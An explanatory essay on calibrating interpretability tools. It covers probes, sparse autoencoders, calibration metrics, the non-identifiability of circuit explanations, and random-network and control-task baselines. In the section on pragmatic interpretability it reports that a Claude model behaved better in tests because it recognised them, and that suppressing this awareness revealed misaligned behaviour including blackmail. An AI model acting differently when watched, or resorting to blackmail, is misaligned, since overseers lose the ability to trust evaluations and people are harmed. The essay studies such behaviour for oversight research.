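# Should interpretability tools report calibrated uncertainty about what a model represents?

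## What interpretability tools claim, and what calibration means

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a model between its input and its output. A language model turns text into numbers, passes them through a stack of layers and turns the result back into text. Each layer computes a long vector of numbers, called an activation, for each position in the text. Anyone with access to the model can read these numbers, but they come without labels for what they represent. Interpretability tools turn activations, or the connections between a model's components, into statements that a person can understand, such as that the model represents a request as dangerous or that one component drives a particular answer.

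People who oversee AI systems have begun to act on such statements. An auditor may use them to decide whether to release a model, and a monitoring system may use them to decide whether to pass a conversation on for review. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) points out that these decisions compare a score with a threshold, so the threshold will be in the wrong place if the score doesn't mean what it seems to mean. This is why it matters whether a tool can attach to its statements a confidence that matches how often they are true. This match is called calibration. If a source is calibrated, about 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence should be true.

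### Four families of tools

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property from a model's activations. The simplest kind multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and passes the total z through the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), to give each input a score between 0 and 1. Researchers usually report the probe's accuracy on new inputs, or its AUROC, the chance that a random input with the property scores higher than a random input without it.

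A sparse autoencoder (SAE) approximates an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each direction is called a "feature", and the output is a list of the active features with their strengths. The usual number for an SAE measures how well the sum reproduces the original activation. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used an SAE with 16,384 features for one layer of Google's Gemma-2-9B model. The rebuilt activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with the originals, where 1 means identical directions.

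Attribution methods score how much each part of the input, or each internal component, contributes to an output. Tiwari and colleagues, for example, used gradients to compute how much the model's preference for "True" over "False" changes, averaged over a dataset, when a feature's strength changes slightly. Other researchers look for a circuit, a subset of components and connections that carries out a behaviour. They typically test a candidate circuit by switching parts of it off, or by copying activations from one run of the model into another ("activation patching"), and report how much the behaviour changes.

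Automated explanations are descriptions in words. A language model can write a label for an SAE feature, and the label is scored on how well it predicts where the feature is active. Verbalizers turn an activation directly into text, without using an SAE's dictionary of features. One kind, the activation oracle, answers questions about an activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents another kind, the natural language autoencoder, in which one language model describes an activation and a second tries to rebuild it from the description alone. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for a reconstruction no better than the average activation and 1 for a perfect one. The paper's autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

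None of these numbers is a probability that the tool's statement is true. Accuracy is an average over many inputs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) observes that the fraction of variance explained compares vectors and does not show whether the description said anything true about the activation. Activation oracles provide even less information, since their answers are plain sentences with no indication of certainty.

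### What a reading of 0.9 supports

Probes look like the exception, because their scores already run from 0 to 1. Take the one that McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained on a middle layer of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. It flags "high-stakes" interactions, those whose text indicates that significant harm might follow. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the training examples and labelled the test data, and the average AUROC on datasets unlike the training data exceeded 0.91. Suppose that this probe returns 0.9 for a user's request. Someone might take the reading to support any of these claims:

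- The request is high-stakes.
- The model's activations encode how high the stakes are.
- The model uses that information when it produces its answer.

The score was trained to match labels on requests, so a score of 0.9 applies at most to the claim about the request. The labels reflect GPT-4o's judgment of what is high-stakes, although McKenzie and colleagues found that human annotators mostly agreed with it. On most of the test datasets, requests with a given score were high-stakes more often than the score implied, so 0.9 did not mean a 90% chance. The scores matched the labels especially badly on a dataset about mental health.

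The encoding claim is about a layer of the model rather than an individual request, so it holds or fails for all requests together, and a score of 0.1 on the next request does not weaken it. A thousand labelled requests can check a thousand claims about individual requests, but together they are evidence about only one encoding claim.

A narrower encoding claim, that the model represents *this* request as high-stakes, does vary from request to request. Labels on requests can't settle that claim either, because the model itself may misjudge the stakes. McKenzie and colleagues wrote a harmless message about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors". The probe classified it as high-stakes, but no longer did so once they deleted the word "emergency". The probe may have been responding only to the word, or the model may itself have represented the message as high-stakes and the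 probe detected that correctly. The label on the request counts the probe's output as an error in either case. The researchers suggest something like the second explanation for jokes that lowered the scores of dangerous requests, where the model may have misread the intent.

Philosophers have made similar distinctions. *Representation in large language models* (2025) sets out three criteria that Harding proposed in 2023: a pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information for its task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property. The 2025 paper drops the misrepresentation requirement, but both accounts distinguish carrying information from using it.

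Experiments show that a model does not necessarily use the information that can be decoded from it. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained tiny language models on strings of nested brackets, where the right closing bracket depends only on which bracket was opened last. They could compute every relevant quantity exactly, and they were able to read three from the models: the depth of nesting, the distance between brackets and the position of the last unclosed bracket. Deleting the directions that encoded depth did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking the single attention link from a closing bracket back to its partner cut accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with about 1 point for blocking a random link. However, further interventions indicated that the depth and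 distance directions do help the attention mechanism find its target. The conclusion that the models did not use a quantity therefore depended on where the experimenters intervened, so a claim about use should name the intervention behind it.

Tiwari and colleagues studied a truth probe on a much larger model that had been instructed to answer deceptively. Only about 12% of the SAE features the probe weighted most heavily were also among those the model's answer was most sensitive to. Removing features in this overlap flipped up to 27% of the answers. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

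A low probe score does not prove irrelevance, either. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in vision models that count objects, swapping some middle-layer activations changed the model's answer, even though probes recovered little about the count from them. It also reports that the count was easy to read from late-layer activations, but swapping those had no effect on the answer. Encoding is also a matter of degree. In *Beyond Decodability* (2026), a probe could identify the speaker from the top layers of a model tuned for speech recognition, even though speaker identity accounted for very little of what those layers contained.

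Calibrating claims about encoding or use requires cases in which the truth about the model is known. The bracket models provide such cases, as do the models that Torrielli and colleagues used to test activation oracles. Each of those models was fine-tuned to keep one of twenty words secret, so every answer from the oracle is clearly right or wrong. Ordinary models lack this ground truth. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) concedes that nobody can directly check whether a description of an activation is accurate, because nobody knows what the activation encodes. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how often a model suspects that it is being tested, they worked around this by comparing inputs that looked more or less like tests. The readings moved in the expected direction. This is good evidence that the readings track something relevant, but it doesn't show how many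 readings were right or wrong, which is needed to measure calibration.

### Measuring calibration

The standard definition comes from work on ordinary classifiers. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a classifier perfectly calibrated if, for every value p between 0 and 1, the probability of being right given a stated confidence of p equals p. No finite set of claims can test this exactly, since few claims share precisely the same confidence. The usual remedy is to sort claims into groups of similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size:

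ECE = sum over groups of (share of all claims in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a tool makes 100 claims about a set of models whose contents are known. It states 50 of them with 90% confidence, and 35 of those (70%) are right. It states the other 50 with 60% confidence, and 30 of those (60%) are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.20 and 0. Each group holds half the claims, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10.

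A tool could improve its ECE by giving less information about individual claims. Of the 100 claims, 65 are right. If the tool stated 65% confidence for every claim, they would all fall into one group with a gap of zero, and the ECE would stay close to zero on fresh claims of the same kind. But an overseer would learn nothing about which claims to trust. This problem shows up in AUROC, which is the chance that a random right claim has a higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. A constant confidence scores 0.5, the same as guessing.

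The Brier score combines the two concerns. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right claim and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. A claim at 90% adds 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. For the example, the measures come out as follows:

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for one half, 60% for the other | 0.10 | 0.245 | 0.55 |
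| 70% for one half, 60% for the other | 0 | 0.225 | 0.55 |
| 65% for every claim | 0 | 0.228 | 0.50 |

The constant answer beats the original tool even on the Brier score, because the tool's overconfidence worsens its score more than its weak ranking improves it. When the 90% claims are lowered to 70%, the tool scores slightly better than the constant answer. Torrielli and colleagues always report ECE and AUROC together for this reason.

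Real systems produce the same pattern. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, asked eleven small models to state their confidence in answers to multiple-choice questions. Google's Gemma3-1B got 25.5% of one set of science questions right and had an ECE of 0.687. A correction brought the ECE down to 0.030, but the AUROC was 0.516, so the model's confidence still barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

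ECE also does not show whether a tool is overconfident or underconfident. Because it is an average, it can hide a large error in one group, so Guo and colleagues also describe maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any group. Small samples inflate ECE. If 100 claims are spread evenly over ten groups, a perfectly calibrated source would have an ECE of about 0.10 by chance alone.

### Rescaling scores on labelled data

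In 2017, Guo and colleagues compared image classifiers and found that a 110-layer network was more accurate than an older 5-layer one, but that its confidence was well above its accuracy. They also found that this can often be fixed without changing the network, by using labelled cases held back from training to fit a small function that converts the network's scores into better probabilities.

Three such functions are in common use. Temperature scaling divides the raw score z by one fitted number T before the sigmoid, and a T above 1 pulls every confidence towards 50%. Platt scaling replaces z with az + b, which can shift the scores as well as stretch them. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases, with as many steps as the data support.

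The extra shift in Platt scaling matters because temperature scaling only divides z by a positive T, which never changes its sign, so a confidence above 50% stays above 50%. Shen proves from this that no temperature can calibrate a source whose confidence is always above 50% but whose accuracy is below 50%. For Gemma3-1B, temperature scaling reduced the ECE only to 0.262, while Platt scaling reduced it to 0.030.

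Interpretability probes need this kind of recalibration. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, trained probes on four language models to tell correct medical statements from incorrect ones. On textbook-style statements the probes ranked fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.775. But their raw scores were poorly calibrated, with an average ECE of 0.341 across the four models and four writing styles. Platt scaling reduced this to 0.135. Isotonic regression reduced it only to 0.234, probably because its step function overfitted the small calibration set. Each test set held roughly a hundred statements, so part of the remaining 0.135 may well be sampling noise.

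Rescaling confidence scores with a strictly increasing function keeps the claims in the same order. If an overseer acts on every claim above some threshold, any threshold on the new scale therefore selects the same claims as some threshold on the old one. Shen uses this argument to show that AUROC stays the same, along with every achievable trade-off between the number of claims accepted and the share of them that are wrong. Temperature scaling is always strictly increasing, and Platt scaling is if a is positive. Isotonic regression can merge neighbouring scores into ties, which may change AUROC slightly, but it never reverses the order of two claims. In Shen's experiments it reduced an average of 20 distinct confidence levels to about 5, which gives an overseer fewer thresholds to choose from.

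Calibrating a tool is therefore easy once labels exist, and its usefulness then depends on how well it ranks cases. Getting the labels is harder. Labels on requests can turn the high-stakes probe's 0.9 into a calibrated probability that a request is high-stakes, but no number of such labels can turn it into a probability that the model encodes the stakes or acts on them.

### Stability, validity and two kinds of uncertainty

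Researchers often support an interpretability claim by repeating the analysis with a different random seed or data sample. If the result barely changes, it is stable. Stability rules out some chance results, but a stable result can still be wrong if the tool makes the same error on every run.

Suppose a detector returns 0.9 whenever a request contains the word "emergency". It is stable, because retraining would produce the same detector. If 90% of the test requests with that word happen to be high-stakes, it is also calibrated at that reading. But it is not valid, because it responds to the word rather than to whether the request is high-stakes, and its calibration will fail once people use the word differently. McKenzie and colleagues checked for this problem by training a classifier on word statistics alone, which performed significantly worse than their probe. The probe evidently picks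 up more than vocabulary, although a single word can still sway it, as with the message about the exit doors.

The truth features reported by Tiwari and colleagues are a subtler case. Across five random seeds, removing the features shared by probe and model always flipped more answers than removing those that mattered only to the probe. The finding is stable, and removing the features affects the output, but neither fact establishes what the features represent. Among 800 statements, removal changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, and the model became no more accurate. That fits features that push the model towards answering "True" at least as well as it fits features that represent what is true.

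A number such as 0.9 can also hide the source of the uncertainty. *Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing* (Wang, Ku and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with olives. Only about 60% of people say that an olive is a fruit, and asking more people would not settle the matter because the category has an unclear boundary. Someone who is shown an olive in a martini glass and told it is a "blicket" might also be 60% sure that an olive on a tree is a blicket, but because one example is too little to learn a word from. Uncertainty from real fuzziness is called aleatory. Uncertainty from too little evidence is called epistemic, and it is the only kind that more data reduces.

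A score of 0.9 from the high-stakes probe might reflect plentiful experience with requests on which reasonable judges divide nine to one, or a guess from a few remotely similar examples. An overseer would want to define "high-stakes" more clearly in the first case and collect more labels in the second. McKenzie and colleagues removed requests that GPT-4o had rated between 4 and 7 on a ten-point scale of stakes, so the published tests provide little evidence about calibration on ambiguous requests, which also occur in live traffic. Both kinds of uncertainty also presuppose that enough data would reveal a single right answer to the question put to the model, or at least a definite degree of ambiguity. Statisticians call this property identifiability, and it may not hold for some claims about a model's insides.

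## Whether there is one right answer to be uncertain about

Researchers disagree about whether questions about a model's internals have a single right answer. Several incompatible explanations may fit all the evidence equally well, and there are philosophical reasons to doubt that phrases like "what the model represents" always refer to a definite fact.

### Explanations as answers to chosen questions

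*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability findings should come with a statement of uncertainty, as findings in other sciences do. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists placed a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. Interpretability methods can similarly produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The paper therefore proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, which requires stating what it estimates.

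On this account an explanation is a surrogate model: a simpler stand-in for the network that answers questions about it. The paper calls these questions causal queries. One query might be what the network outputs for a certain kind of input, and another what it would output if someone forced an activation to zero. The analyst chooses three things:

- μ, a probability distribution over queries, which determines what the explanation has to get right
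- E, the class of admissible explanations, such as all circuits or all linear probes
- D, a measure of how far the surrogate's answer is from the network's

Write C for the network together with the inputs of interest, q(C) for the network's actual answer to a query q, and S_e(q) for the answer that explanation e gives. The risk of e is its average error:

L_μ(e) = average of D(q(C), S_e(q)) over queries q drawn from μ

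The best explanation is the member of E with the lowest risk. The task is identifiable if only one member reaches that minimum, ignoring differences the analyst declared irrelevant in advance. Familiar scores for probes and circuits fit this scheme. For a probe, the queries concern recorded activations, E contains linear classifiers, and D is the classification error. For a circuit, E contains subsets of the network's components, and the usual query is what the network outputs when everything outside the circuit is turned off.

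### Two pathways that fit equally well

The paper works through a network small enough to check by hand. The input X is 0 or 1. Two components, A and B, each copy it, and the output is 1 if A or B is 1. The output therefore always equals X, and either component would be enough to produce it. There are four candidate circuits. To get a circuit's predictions, the analyst sets every component outside it to 0. If X is 1 half the time, the candidates make the following errors:

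| Candidate circuit | Wrong on ordinary inputs | Wrong when the analyst sets A to 1 | Wrong when the analyst sets B to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither component | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| A only | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| B only | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Three circuits predict every output correctly on ordinary inputs, so testing a million more of these inputs would not separate them. A preference for small circuits eliminates the one with both components but leaves A alone and B alone tied. Swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged, so no rule that treats them alike can choose between them.

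A Bayesian analysis would show the tie. Suppose the analyst starts with a probability of 25% for each circuit. The first input with X = 1 rules out the empty circuit and leaves a probability of one third for each of the others, and no further ordinary input changes this. If the analyst considers only circuits with one component, the posterior stays at 50% each for A and B.

A tool that reports only "the circuit is A" hides all this, and repeating the analysis may not reveal it. A search that tries A first and stops at the first success will return A for every dataset and random seed. The result is stable, but the evidence favours A no more than B. An overseer who switched off A to remove the behaviour would find that B still produced it. Researchers have seen something similar in real models, called the "hydra effect", where other components compensate after one that seemed important is removed.

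The uncertainty here is epistemic, but only a new kind of evidence reduces it. When the analyst sets A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1, but the B-only circuit predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the A-only circuit in the same way, leaving all the posterior probability on the circuit with both components. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proves more generally that if some explanation in E answers every query exactly, adding queries can only shrink the set of perfect explanations. In a large network, however, a redundant pathway may operate only in some contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will expose it.

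### How many explanations can fit

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted alternative explanations of small trained networks. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. An exhaustive search found 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. On average, each circuit's neurons could be consistently read as logic gates in about 536 ways, giving more than 45,000 explanations in total. The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for parts of the network that responded to interventions as each algorithm predicted. Both algorithms matched perfectly, in a total of 159 ways.

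As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one explanation, and even the sparsest explanation was not unique.

This is strong evidence that the usual tests of an explanation do not guarantee a unique answer. It is weaker evidence about language models, for which nobody can run such a search. A network with far more capacity than one logic gate needs has room for redundancy, and Méloux and colleagues found fewer explanations when they trained a network on several gates at once. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

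If 45,000 explanations deserve equal weight, each has a probability of about 0.002%. But an overseer rarely needs the whole explanation. If 80 of the 85 perfect circuits contained a particular neuron, and each circuit had equal weight, the probability that this neuron belongs to the circuit would be 94%. A tool can therefore assign a low probability to every full explanation and still assign a high probability to claims about what most of them share.

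Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have a related problem. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out that different dictionaries can reconstruct activations about equally well. One might have separate features for speech and music, while another mixes the two. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) likewise concludes that researchers can now build very large dictionaries, but that these are not yet a reliable inventory of a model's features. The main remedy for redundant pathways is to run more interventions, but for methods that only fit recorded activations, such as probes and SAEs, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends narrowing E, for example by limiting how complex a probe can be.

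### Why a narrow interval can be wrong

A confidence interval usually describes how much an estimate would vary with fresh data. It does not cover the possibility that every explanation being considered is wrong, a problem statisticians call misspecification.

Suppose an analyst of the two-pathway network has never thought of B and considers only the empty circuit and the A-only circuit. Ordinary inputs quickly push the posterior for A-only toward 100%. If she then runs tests that set B to 1, the A-only circuit is wrong half the time, but the empty circuit is wrong every time. If her analysis allows for some noise, these tests will therefore raise the posterior for A-only even further. A posterior only compares the candidates being considered, so it can't show that all of them are poor.

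The 50% error rate is a sign of the mistake. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls the lowest risk achievable within E the residual risk, and recommends reporting it alongside the uncertainty. This helps only if μ includes a test that exposes the mistake. The A-only circuit makes no errors on ordinary inputs, so its residual risk there is zero.

The same thing can happen with a linear probe, which looks for a single direction. Joshi and colleagues note that a concept may occupy several dimensions of a model's activations, in which case probes trained on different datasets can find different directions. With enough data, each probe would have a narrow interval around its direction, but the intervals might not overlap.

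### What evidence each kind of claim needs

A probability can also be attached to the wrong claim. Joshi and colleagues sort interpretability claims into three levels, borrowed from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and argue that evidence for one level does not support claims at the next. Their example is a model's refusal of harmful requests:

| Kind of claim | Example | Evidence needed | What this leaves open |
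|---|---|---|---|
| Associational | Refusal can be decoded from this layer | Recorded activations and labels for whether the model refused | Whether the model uses the information |
| Interventional | Changing this layer changes how often the model refuses | Experiments that alter the activations on a stated set of prompts | Whether other components could do the same, and whether the effect holds on new prompts |
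| Counterfactual | On this prompt, where the model complied, a different activation would have made it refuse | An intervention on the same case, plus a causal model of what stays fixed | Whether the same holds for other prompts |

Joshi and colleagues argue that most counterfactual claims in the field are supported only by interventional evidence, because the standard experiments don't include a model of what stays fixed. This objection seems stronger for concepts than for raw activations. Given the same input and the same random draws, a network computes the same output, so an experimenter can rerun a prompt with one vector changed and see what would have happened. But the rerun does not show that the change affected only the concept of interest, such as harmfulness, and not related concepts. Joshi and colleagues treat it as an open question when such reruns amount to true counterfactuals.

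They also compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the evidence behind them. Between 47% and 54% of the claims could be read as stronger than their evidence, depending on how they treated conventional phrases such as "the circuit". These figures are rough because language models did most of the classification and agreed only moderately with one another. They still matter for calibration because a tool could assign the right probability to "removing these components changes the output" and mislead its users by printing that number next to "this is the circuit".

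### Reformers, pragmatists and sceptics

Statistical reformers would address this by reporting a set of explanations instead of a single one. Such sets are calibrated if, across many analyses, those that claim 90% confidence contain the best explanation 90% of the time. In the two-pathway network, ordinary inputs would yield a set of three circuits, including the right one, and the size of the set would show that the matter is unsettled. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that this need not take much extra computation, since researchers can often reuse stored activations. It exempts exploratory work that only generates hypotheses. The approach still depends on the choice of E, and the paper leaves full Bayesian inference over explanations to future research.

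Pragmatists judge a tool by what people can do with it. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) wrote that his team at Google DeepMind had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and towards work that it could test on current models. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends checking insights on "proxy tasks", which have objective results and stand in for a longer-term safety goal.

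Its main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%, but largely because the model had become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers derived a direction for this awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They only partly understood what was happening inside the model, but that was enough to show that the original result was misleading.

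This approach suits calibration well, because predictions about behaviour either come true or fail. Google DeepMind, for instance, reports that its team expected probes built on SAE features to generalise better to new kinds of data, but found this to be mostly false. If a tool attached probabilities to many such predictions, anyone could check how often they were right. According to the statement, researchers should validate their insights by testing predictions about behaviour, and a measured change in behaviour is better evidence than the observation that a feature appears to represent something.

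But success on one task may not carry over to other settings. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. Joshi and colleagues argue that a proxy task supports wider conclusions only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on the proxy and fail on the real goal. Identifiability therefore still matters when explanations are judged by task success.

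Even the Sonnet result depends on a claim about representation. The 8% indicates how the model behaves without suspecting a test, but only if the subtracted direction mainly carried that suspicion. Google DeepMind calls ruling out side effects a core difficulty. It also mentions that many other directions stopped the model from talking about being tested without bringing out the blackmail that Anthropic's researchers had seen. Anyone who uses the 8% to judge the model's safety therefore needs some confidence in what the direction represents.

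Sceptics question whether claims about representation have a definite answer. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, draw on the philosopher Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem. Suppose seeing a dog causes a certain brain state, and seeing a horse in poor light sometimes causes it too. The state might represent dogs and misrepresent the horse, or it might represent "dog, or horse in poor light" and be accurate both times. A record of what causes the state is consistent with both interpretations.

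The message about "emergency exit doors", which McKenzie and colleagues' probe flagged as high-stakes, raises the same puzzle. Suppose an internal pattern in the model responds to both dangerous requests and this message. The pattern might represent high stakes, in which case it misclassifies the message, or it might represent "high stakes or emergency vocabulary", in which case it classifies the message correctly. If no further fact makes one description correct rather than the other, giving each a probability of 50% would be a mistake, because it implies that one of them is true.

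*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) distinguishes a representation's vehicle, the internal signal that carries it, from its content, the outside condition it stands for. The problem of the two pathways, the choice between A and B, concerns the vehicle. Someone who knew every detail of the circuit could still be unsure about the representation's content.

Landau and Keren allow that models may have representations. They suggest that a state's function may determine its content, so that it represents whatever it has the job of tracking, given how the rest of the system uses it. Older versions of this theory derived that job from evolution, which language models lack, but the philosopher Nicholas Shea accepts that it can come from learning and feedback, so it might also come from training. If training preserved the pattern because it helped the model deal with dangerous requests,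 the response to the exit doors was an error. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) is more cautious. It stresses that language models became capable without anything like the perception, development or evolution behind biological representation, though it does not try to prove that they lack representations.

On the functional view, claims about content can be true or false, but to tell which, an analyst needs more than recorded activations. They would also need to know what later components do with the activation pattern and how training shaped it. Even this might not be enough if emergency vocabulary and real danger rarely appeared without each other in the training data, because tracking either one would have worked equally well during training.

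A tool could instead make a narrower claim. Joshi and colleagues describe a feature that matches the label "honesty" on a dataset in which honest statements also tend to be formal. Because the data support "formality" just as well, Joshi and colleagues treat the label as belonging to the feature and the dataset together. "This feature separates honest from dishonest statements in this dataset" is true or false under any view of representation, so a tool can be calibrated on such claims. Its confidence would not apply to a dataset in which honesty and formality were not correlated.

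### Whether fixing the question settles the answer

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* replies to such doubts that once researchers have chosen μ, E and D to suit their purposes, finding the best explanation becomes an "objective inference problem". This is right in that the error rates in the two-pathway table are facts about the network, and anyone who repeats the tests will find the same ones. But an objective question can have several best answers, as the three-way tie on ordinary inputs shows.

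A unique answer can mislead too. Suppose two analysts consider only circuits with one component. The first tests ordinary inputs and also sets A to 1. The A-only circuit makes no errors and the B-only circuit does, so A is the single best explanation. The second analyst sets B to 1 instead and gets B as the single best explanation. Both tasks are identifiable and both analysts could justifiably report near-certainty, although the network uses both components. The paper acknowledges that its framework does not stop researchers from choosing a question that favours a particular answer. The framework does require them to disclose the choice, so a reader could see that neither analyst had considered a circuit with two components.

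An overseer has less freedom than a researcher to choose queries, because the decision at hand determines which ones matter. Disabling a behaviour requires knowing what happens when components are off, including what B does. An overseer who only wants advance notice of the output can read A and ignore B, since A predicts the output perfectly in normal operation. The claim that A predicts the output can be calibrated on ordinary inputs even if the circuit remains unknown.

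The same test applies to disputes about content. If the descriptions "high stakes" and "emergency vocabulary" lead to different predictions about new requests or the effects of an intervention, we can score those predictions, and a probability for each description has a clear use. If the two descriptions agree on every prediction, no result could show that a tool's confidence in either was too high or too low.

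## Comparisons with random networks and control tasks

An easy way to check an interpretability tool is to run it where there should be nothing to find. If it reports as much there as elsewhere, its reports are weak evidence. Researchers often use a network with random weights, since it has learned nothing.

### Sentiment in an untrained network

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, to demonstrate the problem. The researchers gave BERT random weights, ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged the activations over each sentence. They then computed the principal components of these averages, the directions along which they vary most. Several components correlated with whether the review was positive, with p-values below 0.05. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if the null hypothesis is true,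 which here is that the component and the sentiment are unrelated.) A simple probe also predicted the sentiment of new sentences better than chance.

The correlations are probably due to chance. The researchers tested many components and deliberately did not correct for multiple comparisons, and they do not expect the correlations to survive such a correction. The probe probably succeeds because even a random network turns different words into different vectors, so the average vector still depends on whether a sentence contains "awful" or "wonderful", and a probe can learn the difference. Sentiment can then be decoded from the activations even though BERT has learned nothing about it.

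The paper's appendix describes a test that separates these two claims:

1. Train a probe on the trained network and record its accuracy.
2. Give the network random weights, train a new probe in the same way and record its accuracy.
3. Repeat step 2 until there are B random networks.
4. Count the random networks whose probes did at least as well as the original probe, and compute p = (1 + count) / (B + 1).

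Adding 1 to both numbers ensures that a true null hypothesis yields a p-value below 0.05 at most 5% of the time. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or 0.048, so p falls below 0.05 only if the trained network beats all 20.

Many apparent findings failed this test. Probes for sentiment beat random guessing by a wide margin in every layer of the trained BERT, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on random networks in any layer. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, passed only in the middle layers. The researchers also probed a small language model, Pythia-160M, for the coordinates of named places. The effect was about 100 standard deviations against random guessing and about 25 when they compared the final layers with random networks.

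BERT may still have learned something about sentiment despite the sentiment result. Its advantage over the random networks grew in later layers, and a larger experiment might have confirmed this advantage.

What a comparison can rule out depends on what the researchers randomise. In the test with place names, they kept the model's trained input vectors for each word, so the remaining effect reflects what the later layers add. Shuffling the labels is a weaker check, because even an untrained BERT can pass it if words predict sentiment. Randomly rotating the activations, another option the paper lists, is better suited to testing claims about individual neurons, since a linear probe can rotate its weights to match and perform just as well.

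### Control tasks for probes

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, kept the trained network and randomised the task instead. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech, using 45 possible tags. For the control task they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept wherever it appeared. A probe can only learn these tags by memorising them word by word. Hewitt and Liang called the gap between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control task its selectivity:

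| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes were about equally accurate on the real tags, but the one with 1,000 hidden units did nearly as well on arbitrary labels, so its 97.3% accuracy is poor evidence that ELMo organises words by part of speech. The control also changed the comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity may be easier to read from the first layer.

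*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that accuracy on random tags comes from the probe alone. Its prompting-based probe reached 74.48% accuracy on random tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the study, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The objection seems right, because a random tag depends on the word, and a model's activations encode the word. Low selectivity may therefore reflect what is easy to read from the activations as well as the probe's capacity to memorise.

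Recent work adapts control tasks to the shortcut that a probe might exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore shuffled the success labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis had a higher AUROC with the real labels than with the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

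High selectivity on a control task rules out only the shortcut that the task was built to detect. It doesn't show that a property came from training, which still requires a comparison with a network with random weights. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore goes too far in taking high selectivity to show that a representation genuinely encodes the property.

### Saliency maps that ignore the model

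Comparisons with randomised networks first drew wide attention through work on saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the parts of an image that mattered to a classifier. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) randomised classifiers layer by layer, starting from the output, and compared the maps before and after. Maps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed, as they should. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM stayed the same however much of the network was randomised, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

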